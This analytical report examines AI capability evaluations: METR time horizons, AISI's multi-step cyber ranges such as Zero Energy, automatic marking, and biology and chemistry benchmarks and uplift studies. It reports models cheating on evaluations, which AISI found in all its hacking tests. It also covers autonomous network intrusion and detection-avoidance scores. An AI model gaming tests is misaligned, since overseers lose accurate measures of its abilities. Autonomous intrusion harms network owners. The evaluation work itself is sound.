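Since 8 May 2026, METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. eWeek reported in July 2026 that in a test the previous month, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. AISI must also choose how to score cheating, which it has found in all its own hacking evaluations.

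On 20 November, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, reported that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than anything in the old suite and that others were more open-ended. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse at work that needed judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

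A day later, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared METR-style horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how well models do real work inside the two companies. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred these horizons from the models' scores on a broader index of AI capability rather than using METR's own measurements, so the gap may include errors in that conversion as well as the difference between test tasks and real work.

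Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend. The slower growth is a more serious challenge than the difference in length, because METR's defence of its tidy tasks depends on messier work improving at a similar pace, but four months is too short to show that the pace differs.

AISI later estimated a different kind of time horizon, for mathematics problems that a model must solve without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* cites AISI's estimate of 30 minutes for GPT-6 Astra. This figure is not comparable with the hacking horizons, because models can reason at length and use tools in the hacking tasks.

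AISI's cyber ranges are harder tests of hacking, but in May 2026 it had only two, too few to calculate a time horizon. It has since built a more difficult range. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten it by early December.

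## Multi-step attacks on simulated networks

AISI's narrow tasks each test one hacking skill. Its cyber ranges test whether a model can combine those skills across a simulated network and keep working towards a goal for hours. In the first two ranges, the model starts with access to the network, as an intruder would after breaking in.

### Why a chain is harder than its steps

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and a single failure ends the attack. If the result of one step does not change the odds of the others, the chance of finishing is 0.9 to the power of 32, or about 3%. For an even chance of finishing, the model would need to succeed at each step about 98% of the time.

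Small gains in reliability at each step produce large gains in completed attacks. Raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% doubles the completion rate, from 30% to 60%. Results on a cyber range can therefore jump from one model to the next even when the underlying skills improve gradually.

The 3% figure is too low for a model that can detect a failure and try again. If each try has an independent 90% chance of success, a model allowed two tries per step has a 99% chance of passing each step and a 72% chance of finishing the attack. With three tries per step, its chance of finishing is 97%.

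Retrying does not help if the model lacks the skill a step requires. A model that always passes the first 31 of 32 steps but never the last has an average success rate of 97% per step and never finishes, while a model with a 97% chance at every step finishes more than a third of the time. An early mistake can also make later steps harder. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* addresses this problem by using complete attack scenarios. Irregular found that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they must put the tasks in order or fix their own errors.

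### The December 2025 finding

For the trends report, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on the first three of nine flags in a cyber range it did not name. Reaching each flag takes a sequence of actions. Models increasingly reached the first and easiest flag, but their success rates on the second and third remained low. AISI concluded that frontier models "still struggle" with realistic attacks that require success at several stages.

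The chart supports this conclusion only indirectly, because AISI tested each flag in isolation. A model that seldom reaches the second flag when tested on it alone is unlikely to reach all nine in a row, so the conclusion was reasonable for the models of the time. However, the chart does not show how much worse models do when they must reach the flags one after another, and it omits the last six.

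### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

About four months later, a model completed an entire range called "The Last Ones", which simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours, compared with 12 hours for the longest task in its narrow suite.

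In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the range in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's seven unfinished attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps. If the model had faced the same independent risk of failing at every step and completed 30% of its attempts, the failed ones would have averaged about 12 steps. Seven attempts are too few to be sure, but the difference suggests that the harder obstacles came later in the attack.

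Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment). It got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was weak at attacking industrial systems.

In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had completed both ranges. The results for all three ranges are as follows:

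| Range | Model | AISI's report | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
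| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's reliability. At 95% confidence, three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate between 7% and 65%, and six in ten with a rate between 26% and 88%. AISI's first figure for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones was two in ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). A difference of one success is almost no evidence of which model is better. The stronger evidence of progress is that models were now completing ranges that no earlier model had.

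That progress was much faster than the main trend in the December report implied. If the best models had a one-hour time horizon in mid-2025 and that horizon doubled every eight months, it would not have reached 20 hours until 2028. The comparison is rough because AISI gave models far more tokens on the ranges than on the short tasks it used to calculate that trend.

Tests outside AISI still found models unreliable. The Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab tested AI systems on *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of ranges it introduced in June. The systems could complete a fair share of realistic attack tasks, including moving through company-like networks, but their results varied widely between attempts and they struggled with long chains of actions after breaking in. The lab judged them "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". This is consistent with AISI's spring results, in which even the best model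 failed four times in ten on a network with few defences.

### The effect of token budgets

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the ranges, compared with its usual cap of 2.5 million on short tasks. It later reported that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Under the usual cap, Mythos Preview would have appeared unable to carry out an attack that it could complete with more tokens.

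The number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. According to AISI, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found this relationship in short hacking tasks and software tasks, and its experience with The Last Ones fits it.

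Testers can spend extra tokens on one long attempt or on several shorter ones. A long attempt gives the model room to explore, check its work and retry failed steps, so it can complete a 32-step chain even though the chance of making a mistake somewhere grows with each step. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens would use as many tokens as one attempt of 100 million, but in AISI's tests each would have ended before the model could finish the chain.

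Claude Sonnet 4.5, released near the end of the period that the trends report covers, never completed The Last Ones in five attempts of up to 100 million tokens, so the token budget alone does not explain the breakthrough in April. The comparison is less fair for some older models, because AISI ran GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 only up to 10 million tokens, a third of the smallest budget with which any model has finished.

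Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so its completion rate probably understates what it could do with more tokens. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, which would not be much of an obstacle for an attacker. It also warned that a stalled attempt on a range does not show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

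### Zero Energy

In April, AISI predicted that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models. It has since developed several harder ranges, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises British organisations on cyber security. The hardest is "Zero Energy", which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research.

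*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range. The American security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and the NCSC helped to review its security design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection, which is software that looks for malicious activity on individual machines. AISI's earlier ranges contained deliberate weaknesses that formed a route for the attacker. AISI planted no such route in Zero Energy and gave the model only the objective of gaining administrative control of the research section.

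AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI models so far, but expects to test models from other developers.

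Of the two successful models, GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a cap of 70 million would have stopped at least half of its successful runs.

The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability on the company's risk scale. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

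Zero Energy reached its ceiling as a test the first time AISI used it. Its success rates separate GPT-5.6 Sol from the two newer models but cannot show which of those two is more capable. AISI can still compare the two on time and cost, as it does when models solve the same short task with different numbers of tokens.

### Limits of the Zero Energy result

AISI switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI uses to stop its models from helping with attacks, so the test did not measure what a member of the public could get the models to do. AISI used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

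The network also had an unintended flaw. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reported that a misconfigured router let models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that the remaining obstacles were still difficult, but the success rates do not show how often the newer models would have broken in from the starting point AISI intended. Real networks also contain accidental misconfigurations, so the flaw made the test less controlled but not necessarily less realistic.

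Other conditions made the attack easier than it might be in a well-run company:

- The endpoint protection ran automatically, but no security team monitored the network, and neither people nor AI systems responded to signs of an attack.
- AISI turned off virtualization-based security, a set of Windows protections that isolates sensitive parts of the system, including stored login credentials. It did not work well inside the simulation.
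- The machines lacked security updates issued from September 2026 onwards, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November.
- The objective was narrow. The model only had to gain control of one section, and did not have to steal data or stay hidden for weeks.

The absence of defenders matters most for runs this long, because at GPT-6.2 Astra's median pace a security team would have had more than 15 hours to notice the intrusion and stop it. Zero Energy does not show whether the models would have gone unnoticed for that long. *AgentCyberRange* found that the systems it tested left warning signs when they faced defences, and GPT-6 Astra scored only 52% on Irregular's exercises in avoiding detection. Both findings suggest that active monitoring could make a substantial difference, although neither came from testing these models against a live security team.

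The effect of the simulated company's size and design on the result is harder to judge. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services to manage accounts and security. It also had no real users and none of the outdated systems that build up in older organisations. A cloud-based network might have defences that Zero Energy lacks, but old software and careless users would probably give an attacker more ways in.

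The Zero Energy result is consistent with Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra did not break into any fully hardened target, because AISI's simulated network lacked some protections. A network set up according to much of the standard security advice can still be easier to break into than its best-protected component.

AISI's result may also understate the threat in some respects. Zorz reported that AISI warned a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could improve performance. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, who could choose the target and step in when the model got stuck.

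### The National Cyber Security Centre's response

The NCSC responded on the day AISI published the results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a blog post by Peter Haigh warning that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC told organisations to reassess their cyber risk, expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours.

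This was more urgent than the advice AISI gave with its April results, which stressed basic measures such as regular updates, strict access controls and thorough logging because Mythos Preview had beaten only a weakly defended network. Zero Energy already followed many recommended practices. Faster updates would remove some known flaws, and a smaller internet presence would give attackers fewer places to start, but neither replaces the monitoring and response that the range lacked.

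The NCSC was already warning of greater risk before the Zero Energy results. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported in early November that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, saw a real prospect of such a rise. Horne attributed the danger to AI's ability to find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale, not to new methods of attack. Software makers were already fixing far more flaws than before, including more than a thousand in a single month in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in the exploitation of flaws.

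## Written science questions marked against PhD holders

Unlike its hacking tests, the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) biology and chemistry questions have a human score for comparison, because people with PhDs answered them too. From the results, AISI concluded in the trends report that models have "far surpassed PhD-level experts" in some areas. The strength of that conclusion depends on who the experts were and how reliably AISI marked the answers.

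### How AISI writes and marks the questions

AISI has two private question sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 questions. They cover general knowledge, laboratory techniques, experimental design and the output of computational tools. The questions are open-ended, and answers are typically 100 to 400 words long. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explain in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that a model can do well on multiple-choice questions by ruling out wrong options. Open-ended questions are also closer to the way people use chatbots.

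The writers frame each question as a particular kind of user would ask it. A novice's question might include a common misconception that the model has to correct, while a specialist's might combine two fields of research. The writers try to avoid questions that a simple web search would answer. They also write marking guidance that defines correct, partially correct and incorrect answers. AISI typically tests the questions on people or models two or three times and rewrites whatever proves ambiguous.

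A language model then marks the answers, because human experts would take too long and cost too much. It receives the question, the guidance and the answer, works through them step by step and gives one of four grades: correct, partially correct, incorrect or no answer. It is instructed to accept synonyms but to treat the guidance as exhaustive. A good answer that is not in the guidance therefore gets no credit, whether a person or a model wrote it.

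### Scores on knowledge and troubleshooting

The best biology score rose from about 23% in 2022 to about 61% in 2025, passing the expert baseline in early 2024. The best chemistry score passed its expert baseline about six months later, and AISI described chemistry as "quickly catching up". Part of the remaining gap between the subjects exists because the experts did better in chemistry. Relative to the expert baselines, a model that scored 61% in both subjects would be at +0.6 in biology and less than +0.3 in chemistry.

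AISI reports separately on the troubleshooting questions, which describe common problems in setting up an experiment or checking whether it has worked. The first model beat the experts on these in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model AISI tested beat them. The best scored almost 90% higher than the experts in relative terms. Experts scored 44% on biology troubleshooting, and 1.9 times that is about 84%, so the lead was about 40 percentage points. AISI gives the experts' score in brackets after the claim as "absolute score 44%", which a reader could easily mistake for the model's score.

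A third test uses images. The questions imitate those of a novice who is trying to follow a protocol and needs help with, for example, a contaminated sample, the colonies in a petri dish or the reading on an instrument. AISI ran each of the three types of task, two in bacteriology and one in virology, 20 times per model instead of the usual ten. Experts scored 42% and 64% on the bacteriology tasks and 48% on the virology task.

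Until shortly before the report, models gave far worse advice on these images than a PhD student in a relevant laboratory could. In the second quarter of 2025, a model beat the experts for the first time, but on only two of the three types of task. The AI Security Institute mentions this limit only in a note on the chart in the PDF edition, under a heading that describes models as giving "PhD-level troubleshooting advice from images".

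### How a low baseline enlarges the lead

A model can reach a higher relative score on tests where the experts scored lower. The table shows the relative scores a model would get if it scored 80% on every test.

| Test | Experts' score | Relative score of a model at 80% | Highest possible relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology knowledge | 38% | +1.11 | +1.63 |
| Chemistry knowledge | 48% | +0.67 | +1.08 |
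| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | +0.82 | +1.27 |
| Chemistry troubleshooting | 38% | +1.11 | +1.63 |
| Images, first bacteriology task | 42% | +0.90 | +1.38 |
| Images, virology task | 48% | +0.67 | +1.08 |
| Images, second bacteriology task | 64% | +0.25 | +0.56 |

The same performance gives a relative score more than four times as high on biology knowledge as on the second bacteriology task. Even a perfect model could not reach the +0.6 on that bacteriology task that AISI reports for biology knowledge. Relative scores are useful for tracking results on one test over time, because the baseline stays the same, but they are a poor way to compare different tests.

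The relative scores also depend heavily on which experts AISI recruited. If a stronger group had scored 60% on biology troubleshooting instead of 44%, the best model's relative score would have been about +0.4 instead of +0.9 for the same answers.

On biology knowledge, the experts lost 62% of the marks and the best model lost 39%, or just over a third fewer. On troubleshooting, the experts lost 56% and the best model about 16%, or roughly 70% fewer. Measured by marks lost, the lead in troubleshooting is almost twice the lead in knowledge, compared with one and a half times when measured by relative score (+0.9 against +0.6).

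### Who the experts were

AISI accepted professional experience in place of a PhD, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. Someone with that background may know a lot about dangerous pathogens but have spent little time in a laboratory. AISI does not say how many of the experts came from policy work, how long they had for each question, or whether they answered only questions in their own specialties.

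An earlier exercise suggests what the test conditions probably were. In *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, AISI (2024) tested five models on more than 600 questions in biology and chemistry. The human experts knew the format, could search the web and had up to an hour for each question. Despite these generous conditions, most of the models did about as well as the experts, which is consistent with the trends report's dating of when models passed the experts to early 2024.

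However, few people answered each question. Two experts answered every question in basic biology, and three did so in advanced chemistry and in laboratory automation. In advanced biology, 11 experts each answered only some of the questions. With groups this small, one careless or unusually able person can shift the baseline. AISI calculates the error bars on its charts from the models' success rates, so they do not include this uncertainty. If the trends report's 38% for biology were five points too high or too low, the best model would still lead, by between +0.4 and +0.8.

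The human baseline depends on effort as well as skill. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that when people were paid a fee for each answer, plus a bonus for each correct one, some typed a short wrong answer to questions that looked too hard and moved on. This lowers the baseline and makes the models look better by comparison. AISI tries to prevent it by working with people it knows well and by asking colleagues to look for ways to cheat the payment scheme.

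Models also have an advantage in breadth, because the questions range over much of biology and a PhD covers only a small part of it. A model can beat the specialists' average across the whole set and still be worse than each of them in their own field. The average is probably the fairer comparison for a novice with no expert to ask, but a laboratory that can call the right specialist needs to know how the model compares with that person, which AISI's averages cannot show.

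### How reliable automatic marking is

In the 2024 exercise, AISI compared its automatic marker with human markers. Less than 1% of the time, the automatic marker accepted an answer as correct that the human markers had marked incorrect. It was much less reliable on partially correct answers. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.52 between the automatic marker and the human markers, and 0.8 between the human markers.

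AISI later improved the marker. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen report values of 0.75 to 0.90 on a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha, for finished question sets, depending on who or what wrote the answers. The two measures differ, so the figures do not show exactly how much the marker improved. Most of the gain came from rewriting its instructions. Marking each answer about five times and taking the most common grade added a small further gain.

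A marker can disagree with people at random or in a consistent direction, and consistent errors are more dangerous when comparing people with models. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) developed a statistical method at AISI for distinguishing the two kinds of error. They cite earlier research in which language models gave higher marks to longer answers, to their own answers and to machine-written text in general. Any of these biases could widen the models' lead, including the preference for length, because an expert paid per answer may well write less than a chatbot.

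Their method treats each grade as the result of several influences added together:

φ = β₀ + β₁(marker) + β₂(model) + β₃(marker, model)

Here φ is the marker's judgement of an answer's quality, on a hidden scale that cut-off points divide into grades. The average across all markers and models is β₀. A generous marker has a high β₁, and a model that writes good answers has a high β₂. β₃ measures how much a marker favours a particular model beyond what the marker's generosity and the model's quality would predict. To check AISI's baselines, a researcher would treat the human experts as one more "model" and see whether automatic markers were harsher on them than human markers were.

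Dubois and colleagues fit the equation with Bayesian statistics, which gives a range of plausible values for each influence instead of a single figure. In one example, the markers appeared to disagree badly, with an alpha below zero. Agreement rose substantially once the researchers removed each marker's consistent harshness or generosity, so most of the disagreement was bias rather than noise. All the examples use simulated data, so the paper shows how AISI could detect a biased marker but does not measure how biased AISI's own markers are.

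Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen had looked for one such bias, that markers favour their own answers, by comparing the share of answers that people and the automatic marker graded as correct. They found no sign of it. They also warn that a marker that works well on a weak model's answers may fail on a stronger model's, so human experts usually mark 50 answers from each new system as a check. In the trends report, AISI still called validating automatic markers a "significant focus" of its work on methods.

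Marking errors are unlikely to explain the largest leads over the PhD baseline. To account for the whole lead, they would have to add about 23 points to the best model's score in biology knowledge and about 40 in troubleshooting. Small errors could matter more where the scores were close, and could easily change when a line crossed its baseline by a few months.

Refusals can lower a model's score. The marker records "no answer" when a model declines for safety or legal reasons, or seems reluctant to answer. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen therefore find it useful to calculate the share of correct answers twice, once over all questions and once over those the model attempted. The two figures can differ greatly for biology questions. In a separate test of knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions but did better than almost every other model on the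 rest.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The pathogen test comes from SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics. Its best-known test, the Virology Capabilities Test, addresses several of the weaknesses in AISI's baseline. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 virologists, with an average of nearly six years' research experience, contributed more than 500 questions from their laboratory work. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then dropped the questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, leaving 322, of which 221 include an image.

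The virologists in the human comparison averaged 22.1%, even though each answered only questions in their stated specialties. They could also use the internet, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, which rates the test as more informative than other common sets of biology questions.

SecureBio also reports the share of experts that each model beat on the questions those experts had answered. This is stronger evidence than beating an average.

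| Model | Score | Relative to the experts' 22.1% | Experts beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 33.6% | +0.52 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | +0.70 | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | +0.98 | 94% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version | 52.0% | +1.35 | All |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 54% | +1.44 | All |

The last two rows come from tests in 2026. In April, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 beat every virologist who had taken the test, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* recorded a slightly higher score for the next model, which OpenAI released to a limited group in June.

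These results are good evidence that AISI's broad finding does not depend on its particular questions or experts. They also show that a relative score can be misleading. On AISI's scale, GPT-5.6 Sol would score +1.44 in virology, far above the +0.9 of the best model in AISI's troubleshooting test, although it got nearly half the virology questions wrong. The percentages in the last column have limits too, because many experts answer only a few questions. On another SecureBio test, which covers very rare biological knowledge, the only expert GPT-5.5 did not beat had answered just two questions.

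AISI and SecureBio agree on when models caught up with experts in biology. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the first model to beat the median virologist on SecureBio's test, came out in February 2024, the same quarter in which models passed AISI's expert baseline in biology. Two-thirds of SecureBio's questions contain an image, yet models passed the experts on the full test more than a year before any model passed them on AISI's image tasks. The baselines probably explain much of this gap, since a model needed only 22% to match SecureBio's virologists but between 42% and 64% to match AISI's experts. The date on which models "overtake experts" therefore depends partly on how hard the questions are for people.

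Low expert scores also raise doubts about what the answer keys represent. SecureBio's keys record the consensus of the few virologists who wrote and reviewed each question, but other virologists in the same specialty usually answered differently. SecureBio concludes that models are surprisingly good at finding the expert consensus, perhaps because their training data contains the views of many specialists. In a few cases, models' answers consistently differed from the key. If some keys are wrong, a better model could lose marks for correct answers, and the highest achievable score would be below 100%.

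Scores from different versions of the test are easy to confuse. Some developers use only the questions without images. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that Code World Model roughly matched the expert baseline on the 101 such questions in the 322-question version. Because the model was built for programming, this suggests that matching the baseline is no longer much of an achievement. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, refers to a version with 279 questions, of which 107 need no image. It warns against treating a model's result on the text questions as its score on the whole test.

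In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a member of SecureBio's AI team described many other biology tests as "pretty much saturated", meaning they can no longer measure progress. AISI's troubleshooting questions may be nearly saturated too, since a score of 84% leaves at most 16 percentage points for better models to gain.

### From written answers to laboratory work

Whoever writes a question has already noticed that something went wrong and chosen which details to include, so the person or model answering it has less to work out. In a laboratory, a beginner may not notice contamination, or may describe everything except the step that caused it. SecureBio accepts that asking such a detailed question takes some expertise, but replies that manuals, tutorials and the same AI models can help a beginner get far enough to ask. AISI's image tasks reduce the problem by using pictures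 and a novice's wording, though someone at AISI still chose the pictures.

A good written answer also doesn't show that a model can help someone do hands-on lab work. AISI holds that short questions measure a model's knowledge effectively, but that knowledge alone doesn't make a model a helpful scientific assistant. AISI treats uplift studies as the gold standard for measuring that helpfulness, although they are slow and expensive.

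SecureBio's longer conversations with models show abilities and faults that a question set would not reveal. Three of its scientists spent about 22 hours questioning pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. When given a set of samples and a research aim, the model proposed experiments that largely matched those in a study not yet published. It also misread some published papers and kept defending its mistaken conclusions until someone pointed out the error. A specialist would be far more likely than a novice to catch such mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help on tasks with both beneficial and harmful uses, but SecureBio found that it still needed human input because its judgement was limited.

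Working scientists were slow to use these abilities. After the original virology test, SecureBio asked some of the participants whether a model that matched their performance would make them more productive, and almost all expected large gains. Yet everyone it asked said they did not use language models in their work.

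## Laboratory protocols, DNA design and studies with novices

Besides testing how well models answer questions, AISI has asked them to write full laboratory protocols and design pieces of DNA, and has studied novices who plan or carry out experiments with a model's help. The gains are clearest in written work. In the largest public trial in a real laboratory, which a separate organisation ran in 2025, novices with access to models were no more likely to finish the main sequence of tasks than novices with only the internet.

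### Protocols on a ten-point scale

AISI calls its protocol tests long-form tasks. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink explain in *Long-Form Tasks* that in each one the model gets a high-level goal and must write step-by-step instructions for reaching it. A good answer is more than 3,000 tokens long, about ten times the length of an answer to a typical short question. A model can write in seconds what would take a human expert several hours.

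Another language model grades the answer against a rubric written by specialists, with levels from 0 to 10. A protocol must meet the requirements of each level before it can reach the next, so the model works upwards and stops at the first requirement the protocol fails. A score below 5 means an essential part is missing and the experiment would not work as described. AISI calls a protocol that scores 5 or more "feasible", and a higher score means it is more likely to succeed. The model grades each answer ten times, and AISI takes the median.

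This scoring method can underrate good protocols. A protocol that misses one requirement at level 3 scores 2, even if it meets every requirement from level 4 to level 8. AISI therefore also gives partial credit for each correct element, wherever it appears in the rubric.

The AI Security Institute reports that models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. Its chart covers three tasks, one each in bacteriology, virology and chemistry, which is a narrow base for conclusions about laboratory science in general.

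An example from 2024 shows how much the results depend on the marker. AISI asked models how to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the new gene spread through pollen. The marker rated 86% of answers from OpenAI's o1-preview and 61% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet as feasible. Human experts then checked a small sample of the "feasible" answers from various models and downgraded more than 70% of them. If the same proportion of o1-preview's feasible answers had dropped below 5, the threshold for feasibility, only about a quarter of all its answers would have counted as feasible.

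These protocols often failed to name the particular piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant, which the rubric required. The marker often accepted a generic description, but the experts kept strictly to the rubric and did not. Pencharz and colleagues questioned whether the requirement mattered much to the experiment's success, so the marker may have been too lenient or the rubric too strict. As with the written questions, the marker can also be too harsh on a valid method that its guidance leaves out.

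AISI later tested selected protocols in a laboratory and found them feasible. This is better evidence than a marker's score, but AISI does not say how many protocols it tested, how it chose them or who carried them out. An experienced scientist might fill a gap in the instructions without noticing it. To validate the threshold of 5, AISI would also need to show that protocols scoring below it fail.

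AISI lists protocol writing among the tasks on which models outperform PhD-level experts. It gives the experts' score for its written questions but not for protocol writing, so outsiders cannot tell how large the models' lead is.

### Plasmid design

Plasmids are circular pieces of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. To design one on a computer, a model must identify the DNA sequences it needs, retrieve them from online databases, join them in the right order and save the result as a correctly formatted text file. AISI gives models web search and specialist biology software for this work.

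In the easier version of the AI Security Institute's test, the model receives the database reference for each sequence and only has to look up the sequence. The best models now do this correctly every time, according to the chart in the report's PDF edition. In the harder version, the model gets a high-level description and must work out which sequences it needs and where to find them. Scores on this version were still rising in 2025.

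Both versions test retrieval, which is only part of designing a plasmid. Models still struggled to design a whole one, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order. AISI nevertheless suggested that AI assistance might cut the work from weeks to days. Both can be true if the user knows enough to correct the order, but a novice may not notice the error.

Models have since improved at related tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, cites tests in which AI agents beat the median human expert at designing DNA fragments and at laboratory automation. Even with a perfect design, someone still has to make the DNA and get it to work in cells.

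### Novices who write protocols

In one uplift study, AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for a virology procedure, using either frontier models or only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group with models (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

The 4.7 figure is a ratio of odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so it does not mean that people with models were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. For example, a 20% chance of success is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives 1.175, which is a 54% chance, or 2.7 times the original 20%. AISI has not published either group's success rate, so the actual difference could be any of those in this table, among others.

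| Success rate with internet only | Rate with a model, at 4.7 times the odds | Range from the confidence interval | Increase in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 13–29% | 4.0 times |
| 20% | 54% | 41–66% | 2.7 times |
| 50% | 82% | 74–89% | 1.6 times |
| 80% | 95% | 92–97% | 1.2 times |

The effect is real in every row, because the confidence interval stays well above 1, but its practical meaning varies. Four out of five people with a model still fail in the first row, while most people in the last row would have succeeded without a model.

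It is also unclear how much of the work the participants did themselves. A model can write a protocol alone, so a participant could submit its answer without understanding it. That would still matter to anyone worried about misuse, but it would be weak evidence that the participant could follow the protocol.

Other studies of written or computer-based work have had mixed results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a 2026 study in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet across eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports less uplift among people with little scientific training who were asked to plan entire attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

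Their study, led by Amazon, had three groups. The first planned with a model from the start, the second planned without one, and the third planned without one and then used a model to revise the plan the next day. This design separates how much a model helps people create a plan from how much it helps them improve one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some plans written with a model's help got expert-level ratings for their instructions, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. A plan also includes getting materials and avoiding detection, so better laboratory instructions may do little to improve its chance of success.

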